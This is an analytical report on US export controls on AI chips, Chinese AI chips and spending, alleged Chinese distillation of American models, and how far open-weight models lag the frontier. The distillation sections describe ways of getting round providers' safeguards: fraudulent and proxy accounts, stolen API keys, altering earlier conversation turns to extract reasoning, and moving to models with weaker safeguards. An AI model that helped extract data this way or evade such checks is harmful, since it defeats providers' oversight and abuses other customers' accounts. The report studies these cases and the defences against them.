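BIS filed its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to a Chinese company. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule treats companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran, in the same way.

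Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including their indirect owners. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later supplies a Chinese company on this scale. The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a linked whole, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. That is about 760 H100s:

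12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

The limit is equivalent to only about 200 of the newer GB300s, which fit in three racks. DeepSeek's V3 cluster was 2.7 times the limit. A company using H100s and staying just under the limit could repeat V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months, so the rule would not prevent the training of a model of 2024 quality. Training a current flagship this way would take far too long.

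The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the seller files reports. Another provision makes it harder for foreign chip factories to treat an advanced chip as harmless when its designer is from a restricted country. BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. That rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration, had never been enforced.

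| Requirement | Whom it affects | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips going to data centres that supply Chinese companies above the limit | Exporters, resellers and data centres | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licence for chips going to the five countries | Sellers, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent | From 19 November 2026 |
| Completion of qualifying shipments already under way | Shippers | By 21 December 2026 |
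| Licence to continue existing services above the limit | Data centres already supplying Chinese companies | By 17 February 2027 |

The rule's 90-day period applies to data centres with existing Chinese customers, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says it applies to companies with pending chip sales. The licence requirement applies to the chips, but AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's research, describes remote access itself as now being an export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would give BIS explicit power over remote access.

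The rule came out amid a scandal over Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Commerce replied that it had opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia's board has since reinstated Huang by a unanimous vote on 23 November (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

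The scandal probably sped up the rule, but it did not produce the idea. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September. The scandal may explain why the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) states in its press release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

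Chinese companies had expected the U.S. data-centre chip rule. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on three unnamed sources, that some were asking data centres abroad to reserve capacity. Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures.

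The rule still has gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese developers to reverse their old arrangement by training at home and running models overseas. That would make sense, because answering users is easier to split into small pieces than training. Two hundred GB300s are enough for three copies of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. A foreign host that downloads K3 and runs it for its own customers is not supplying a Chinese company, so it appears to fall outside the rule.

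### Chinese chips

Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. Its 910C performs 16-bit arithmetic at about 80% of the speed of an H100 and about a third of the speed of a GB300. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack by about two-thirds, but uses nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so power is less of a constraint than making enough chips.

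Huawei has not been able to order openly from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, since 2020. It depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei got around part of this problem through another company, which ordered more than two million processor dies from TSMC on its behalf. The new requirements for chip factories are meant to prevent a repeat. The controls also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside an AI chip's processor. A December 2024 rule restricted this memory and more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

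Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Other forecasts were several times higher. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated that, even on a generous forecast, Huawei's 2025 output would be about 5% of Nvidia's in total computing power. He expected the share to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia's chips were improving faster.

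Software is a further obstacle, since most AI code relies on Nvidia's tools. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia for training. Since then, Zhipu has trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware, and DeepSeek has written V4's software to run on both Huawei and Nvidia chips. For now, Chinese chips help most with running models, which frees Nvidia chips for training.

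### How the two countries compare

A common comparison for 2025 put capital spending at about $350 billion for the largest American technology companies and under $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Bank of America's estimate for China, which included government investment, was up to $98 billion. American spending was therefore roughly three and a half to nine times China's, depending mainly on whether government investment is counted.

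Early plans for 2026 suggested a wider gap between American and Chinese spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion or so. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of the largest Chinese buyers of AI chips, reportedly planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan over three years, roughly $18 billion a year.

Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. Chinese companies pay less for construction but more for smuggled chips, and some American spending goes to warehouses and ordinary servers. Epoch AI, a research institute, counted chips instead in its 2025 survey of known AI supercomputers, and found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. The survey left out most of the world's chips. It also classified clusters by location, so one in Johor that a Chinese company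 rents was counted as Malaysian.

### Whether the controls explain the lag

Supporters of the controls argue that a shortage of chips is the main reason Chinese companies trail American ones. Liang Wenfeng's complaint about chip bans and Moonshot's shortage of computing power after K3's launch fit this view. Buyers' willingness to pay $2.8 million for a rack on the black market also fits, because it suggests they badly need the chips.

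Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own technology. Nvidia had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but other evidence supports his argument. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links between chips, and Huawei gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

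Both claims could be true, since controls could hold Chinese companies back this year and still make them stronger rivals in ten years. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without controls, and both overstate their case. Chinese companies might have made some of the same progress anyway. Most of V3's saving came from mixture of experts, which Google had developed without any shortage of chips. Huawei was making Ascend chips before 2022, and Beijing's reluctance to admit the H20 and H200 suggests it would have favoured domestic chips regardless. More chips might not have put Chinese companies ahead either, since Meta's experience with Llama 3.1 shows that having plenty does not guarantee a lead.

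The best evidence would be a comparison of Chinese and American models trained with the same computing power. If they performed equally well, chips would explain most of the Chinese models' lag, but if the Chinese models were still worse, the cause would lie in data, staff or methods. American laboratories with closed models do not publish the figures needed for this comparison.

The November rule allows a cruder test. If rented chips were important and BIS enforces the limit, models that Chinese companies begin training in 2027 should fall further behind the American frontier than K3 did. If the lag stays the same, that would suggest that efficiency, Chinese chips or smuggling had made up for the lost chips, and only the first two would support Huang's argument. Distinguishing between them would require knowing which chips the companies used, which they have good reason not to disclose after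 the accusations against Moonshot. Huawei's output is easier to check. If the controls are building a rival to Nvidia, Huawei's share of the two companies' combined computing power should rise, but McGuire expects it to fall.

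## Training on the answers of American models

American officials say the Chinese companies progress so fast partly because they train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. The officials also cite efficient methods and smuggled or rented chips.

### How distillation works

A developer sends many prompts, such as programming tasks, to a strong model, called the teacher. Software collects the answers and discards bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text. A developer that owns the teacher can also train the student to match the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, as DeepSeek does with V4's specialist models. An outsider who uses an API usually gets only the text.

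The most valuable text is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer, because a student model trained on it learns how to reach a solution. American companies therefore hide or summarise much of this reasoning. A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, write new tasks or clean up training data.

Much distillation is lawful and routine, such as when developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models made by training Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its answers.

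OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to companies in China or to their foreign subsidiaries. Chinese developers that want answers from Anthropic's Claude usually go through resellers. Anthropic says these resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and other customers' stolen API keys.

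Using a stolen payment card is a crime almost everywhere, but breaking a company's terms of service is mainly a breach of contract. It is also doubtful whether anyone owns the copyright in machine-written text. Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. American companies are in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

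### What the American companies and the White House alleged

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect answers automatically and disguised where their requests came from. The press reports give no count of accounts or exchanges. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, whose report The News carried.

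When *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages it used to train V3 included text those models had generated. In testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited DeepSeek's description of using external data as support for the accusation. That is weak evidence, because nearly every developer uses external data.

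In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer), through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting answers. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

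The White House joined in the accusation on 23 April, in a memorandum to government departments from Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' abilities on an "industrial scale". The Next Web reported that he promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the perpetrators accountable. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

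Anthropic made much larger accusations in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February. Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic had ever measured, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic says Alibaba used the harvested reasoning to train three generations of Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. Customers who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers, and Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

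These reports contain far more detail than OpenAI's memo, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic has not published the underlying logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips to China. Still, the reports describe the number of accounts, the duration of each campaign and the methods specifically enough that an accused company could rebut the claims.

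### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale.

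Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Outside researchers also objected that Kratsios had offered no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

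Xia's reply rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's ability, since nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks. But Moonshot could still have added a last round of training on Fable's answers, because post-training can be quick. DeepSeek's post-training of V3 took only about 5,000 chip-hours, or two and a half hours on the whole cluster, though K3's was far more elaborate.

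The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim on 8 September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, without saying how much or how they knew.

Anthropic's September report does not support this. Its section on Moonshot describes requests that went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and less capable line of Claude models. The only developer it names as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because Fable's safeguards hindered it. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from a reseller. On the published evidence, though, K3 is much more likely to have learned from Opus than from Fable.

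The agencies' advisory has other weaknesses. It says DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of the American models DeepSeek used includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. These problems don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details.

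None of the six companies named in the US advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless, that distillation was common practice, and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). The argument that distillation is common responds to complaints about the technique itself but doesn't address the use of fake accounts.

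### How much text the exchanges contain

Anthropic counts exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens. A short answer might be 200 tokens, and one that works through a hard problem might be 10,000. The table assumes an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, or about 1,500 words. The agencies' description, "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", suggests an average roughly in the thousands.

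| Company | Period | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Tokens, at 2,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.3 billion |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 26 billion |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 0.8 billion |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 302 billion |
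| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 46 billion |
| Zhipu | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 24 billion |

Alibaba trained Qwen3, its main model family of 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. Even the largest campaign is small by comparison:

151 million × 2,000 = 302 billion tokens

302 billion / 36 trillion ≈ 0.8%.

Moonshot's 46 billion tokens would be 0.3% of the 15.5 trillion it used to train Kimi K2. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would be 0.002% of V3's training text. If the average answer were five times as long, Alibaba's share would still be about 4%.

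The true amount of training data may be lower than Anthropic's count, because companies discard bad answers and some of the exchanges had other purposes, such as when Alibaba's staff used Claude to help build their training software. It could be higher, because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and the companies also used models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

### Why a small amount can matter

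American models' answers make up less than 1% of the training text, but they matter because developers use them in post-training, after the model has been trained on trillions of tokens and acquired most of its knowledge. They would have little effect if developers mixed them evenly into the rest of the text. By post-training, the model can often solve a hard problem if it happens to start the right way. A few good examples can teach it which approach to take, such as checking intermediate results or testing code before handing it over.

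In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%. The method clearly worked, though the exact gain is uncertain because the competition has only 30 questions.

DeepSeek's R1 paper compared distillation with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to 47% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Training a model of the same size on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, brought it to 73%. Compared with those 800,000 examples, the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to Moonshot are plenty, while the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek are fewer than DeepSeek used for its own small models.

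Distilled examples also make later reinforcement learning more productive. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. Examples from a stronger model can raise its success rate from zero to 10 percent, and it can then improve through its own attempts. It can even outperform the stronger model this way, which rarely happens with imitation alone.

Token counts are an especially poor measure of an American model's influence when it acts as a judge. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria. A grade may take only a few tokens, but it affects what the model being trained learns from a whole answer.

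### How much of the progress distillation explains

The agencies call distillation "the critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and Anthropic says their advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic's wording is easier to defend. The companies are unlikely to have run thousands of fake accounts to collect data they did not need. The campaigns also targeted coding, tool use and long tasks, where good examples are expensive to make and Chinese models have improved quickly.

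But distillation can't supply a model's architecture or the engineering needed to train it. A developer can't learn from Claude's answers how to balance the load among 896 experts, shrink an attention cache or keep a training run stable across thousands of chips. The model being trained must also be strong already. Anyone willing to break the rules can buy Claude's answers from a reseller, but very few companies can train a model that could learn as much from them as K3 could.

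Just Security argues that China's apparent efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone. That is plausible for the quality of the models, since distilled data may help explain why V3 was so good for its size. It is much less plausible for the amount of computation used in training. V3 took about an eleventh of the training operations of Llama 3.1 405B because it uses far fewer parameters per token, which has nothing to do with its data.

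The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but buying answers is cheap. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.6's answers, even Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would cost about $7.5 million, plus the prompts. Distillers mainly save on the research that made the teacher model good enough to copy.

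The evidence that distillation was essential to R1 is weak. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match, so DeepSeek could copy little of it. DeepSeek also published its reinforcement-learning method, and other researchers soon got similar improvements in smaller models without training on a stronger model's outputs. The evidence is stronger for the agent models of 2026, because Anthropic has described how several companies extracted Claude's reasoning and turned it into training data.

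Distillation probably explains a meaningful part of the recent gains in coding and agent work, but little of the progress in architecture and training efficiency. A developer could measure its effect by post-training two copies of the same model, one with American models' answers and one without. The accused companies have good reason not to publish such a comparison. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the September report gives no figures.

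### Defences and what they could reveal

To make distillation harder, American providers look for groups of accounts that behave alike, block suspicious requests and ask some users to prove their identity. Anthropic also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes a copied transcript less useful for training. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic restricted how new API customers can alter earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to get the model to reveal more.

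The security agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a stolen dataset without alerting the thief, but The Next Web points out that innocent customers would sometimes get worse answers too, with no way of knowing.

One company's defences may send distillers elsewhere. After Zhipu gave up on Fable, Anthropic saw Zhipu employees switch to Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Chinese developers can also keep using the answers they have already collected, or learn from one another's open-weight models.

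Kratsios said in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last as detection improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The defences of autumn 2026 will test that. If they work and distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, Chinese models that enter post-training in 2027 should fall further behind in coding and agent tasks, the abilities the campaigns targeted. If those models keep pace even though American providers have cut off most of the supply of answers, the agencies were wrong to call distillation central.

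The November rule on renting chips abroad complicates this, because a shortage of computing power could also slow the companies. Such a shortage would probably also limit the size and general knowledge of new models, whereas a loss of American answers should show first in the skills learned during post-training. The number of exchanges that providers detect will be a less reliable sign, since it would fall whether distillers stopped or got better at hiding.

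## How far the models lag behind the American frontier

Estimates from 2026 put the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, two to ten months behind the best closed American models. Much of the variation comes from differences in how people measure the gap.

### How to measure a lag

To measure the lag, a researcher picks a series of scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, for example every five percentage points. The lag at each score is the time between when a closed model first passes it and when an open-weight model first does.

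OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such marks when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones on its release on 20 January 2025. Counting the days month by month gives

18 + 31 + 30 + 31 + 20 = 130 days ≈ 4.3 months.

The lag estimate means that the best open-weight model in January 2025 was about as good as the best closed model of September 2024. It doesn't show when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model. Lags recorded for recent closed models are also biased toward short ones. If a closed model reached a performance level three months ago, any lag already recorded for it must be under three months, and longer lags can't have been observed yet. Researchers avoid this bias by assigning each lag to the date when the open-weight model caught up.

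A single Chinese release can reach several score levels at once, including some that American models reached long before. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached one level about ten months after an American model had, although overall it was less than ten months behind. The average lag across all levels therefore tends to be longer than the lag based only on a new model's best score.

### The main estimates

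The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which no model had yet scored significantly higher. On average, that date was four months earlier.

Epoch's average lag of four months is the time open-weight models take to become plausibly level. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must have the higher score outright, which is closer to what most people mean by catching up, the average lag rises to six months.

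In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks, whose tasks anyone can look up, and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. These estimates come from applying the threshold method to the 17 benchmarks, with about 110 pairs of dates.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, is the US government body that tests AI models. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI borrowed its method from the design of school exams, where a statistical model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task is

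1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

CAISI scales its ability scores so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of success on a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

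DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. These six of CAISI's nine benchmarks show where the difference came from:

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 74% | 79% | 81% |
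| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking exercises | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first three and falls well behind on the last three, none of which DeepSeek had reported. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its weighting still matters, because the three benchmarks on which V4 Pro did worst, out of nine, carry half the total weight. CAISI weights five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each.

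V4 Pro was also not clearly the best Chinese model at the time. It scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, a composite run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, two points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). The eight-month estimate may therefore slightly overstate the lag for the Chinese frontier as a whole.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, fitted curves to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can manage tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. Individual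 models can be much further behind. METR's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was about the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest estimate. It uses an Artificial Analysis index built to compare old and new models on one scale, and counts the days from when a closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open-weight model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had been released in the 29 days between.

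| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Composite index, averaged over every day | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Threshold method | 9 public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Threshold method | 8 private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9 benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, from METR's data | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
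| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on a composite index | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model a month later | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Except for CAISI's, these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. So far this has made little difference. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, about three months further back than Moonshot's. The Chinese companies' closed models had also not been clearly better than their open ones. In the spring, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, while Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed could make the distinction matter more.

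### Where Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro ranked

Kimi K3 came third on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot released it in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Raschka's figure of a 95-day lag for K3 fits this well, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 95 days before the 27 July date Moonshot had promised for K3's weights.

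Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the Artificial Analysis index in fourth place in October with 55 points, three behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). The earlier K3 had scored 57 on a previous version of the tests, but scores only 44 on the new one. K3.1 Pro also placed above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

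K3.1 Pro did not stay near the top. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It was still the best open-weight model on the index Raschka used, with 337 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 368.

K3.1 Pro ranked lower on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 sessions in which users gave models their own long tasks. It came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

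### Why the estimates differ

The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to the public ones more than closed developers do. Either kind of developer may train on tasks similar to the tests, keep whichever changes raise the scores, or fail to remove the test questions from the training text. K3 is a partial exception because it came second to Fable 5 on a private Artificial Analysis test of long office tasks.

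Some of the lag on private tests may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret, they often avoid the Chinese developer's own API and use an outside company that hosts the weights. A fault in the host's software can lower the scores without anyone noticing. The problem is common enough that in August 2026 Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much accuracy each host preserves. Such faults probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented and first checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

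Missing results can distort the measured lag in either direction. The lag looks too long if the first open-weight model capable of reaching a given score was never tested, and too short if the untested model was closed. Benchmarks usually include more closed models, which also gives those models more chances of a lucky score. OpenAI had access to questions from FrontierMath, a private benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and testers have sent puzzles from ARC-AGI, another private benchmark, through closed companies' APIs. If this raised the closed models' scores, the estimate of eight to ten months is too long.

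Most benchmarks use tasks that a program can mark, and a model can do well on those while being unreliable at ordinary work. When K3 came out, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. Agent Arena's later results support the warning. K3 scored −4.5% on a measure of how reliably it ran computer commands, while K3.1 Pro scored +7.9%. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. This is plausible because closed developers have more business customers and see more real work, but nobody has estimated how many months of lag the difference represents.

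All these estimates leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Epoch's data, for instance, include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind but give it no score. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, though they have less computing power to spare for them. If an American company finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a Chinese competitor releases its own immediately, the American company's real lead is three months longer than any public comparison shows.

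About six months seems a better estimate of the lag in general ability in spring 2026 than four or ten. Epoch's stricter rule gives this figure, which also allows for the faults that lengthen the lag on private tests. Later tests of single skills gave similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in following furniture-assembly instructions from photographs, in results published in September, and six to seven months in hacking, in results published in October. K3.1 Pro may have shortened the general lag since the spring, but the evidence is mostly from public tests.

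### Whether the gap is shrinking

Raschka's lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. On the 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was smallest around the time of R1 and then grew, at least until the spring of 2026. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so its later figure of four months is a slight increase. The gap on Epoch's index then narrowed from an average of eight points in the first five months of 2026 to five on 1 September, after K3's release.

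Mozilla's curves imply that open-weight models are catching up. The length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. They are 0.8 of a doubling behind, so at these rates they would draw level in about eleven months. Such forecasts deserve caution. Dborin measured how long open models took to match earlier closed-model scores, and forecast in *Prediction* that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka put the best open model 93 days behind.

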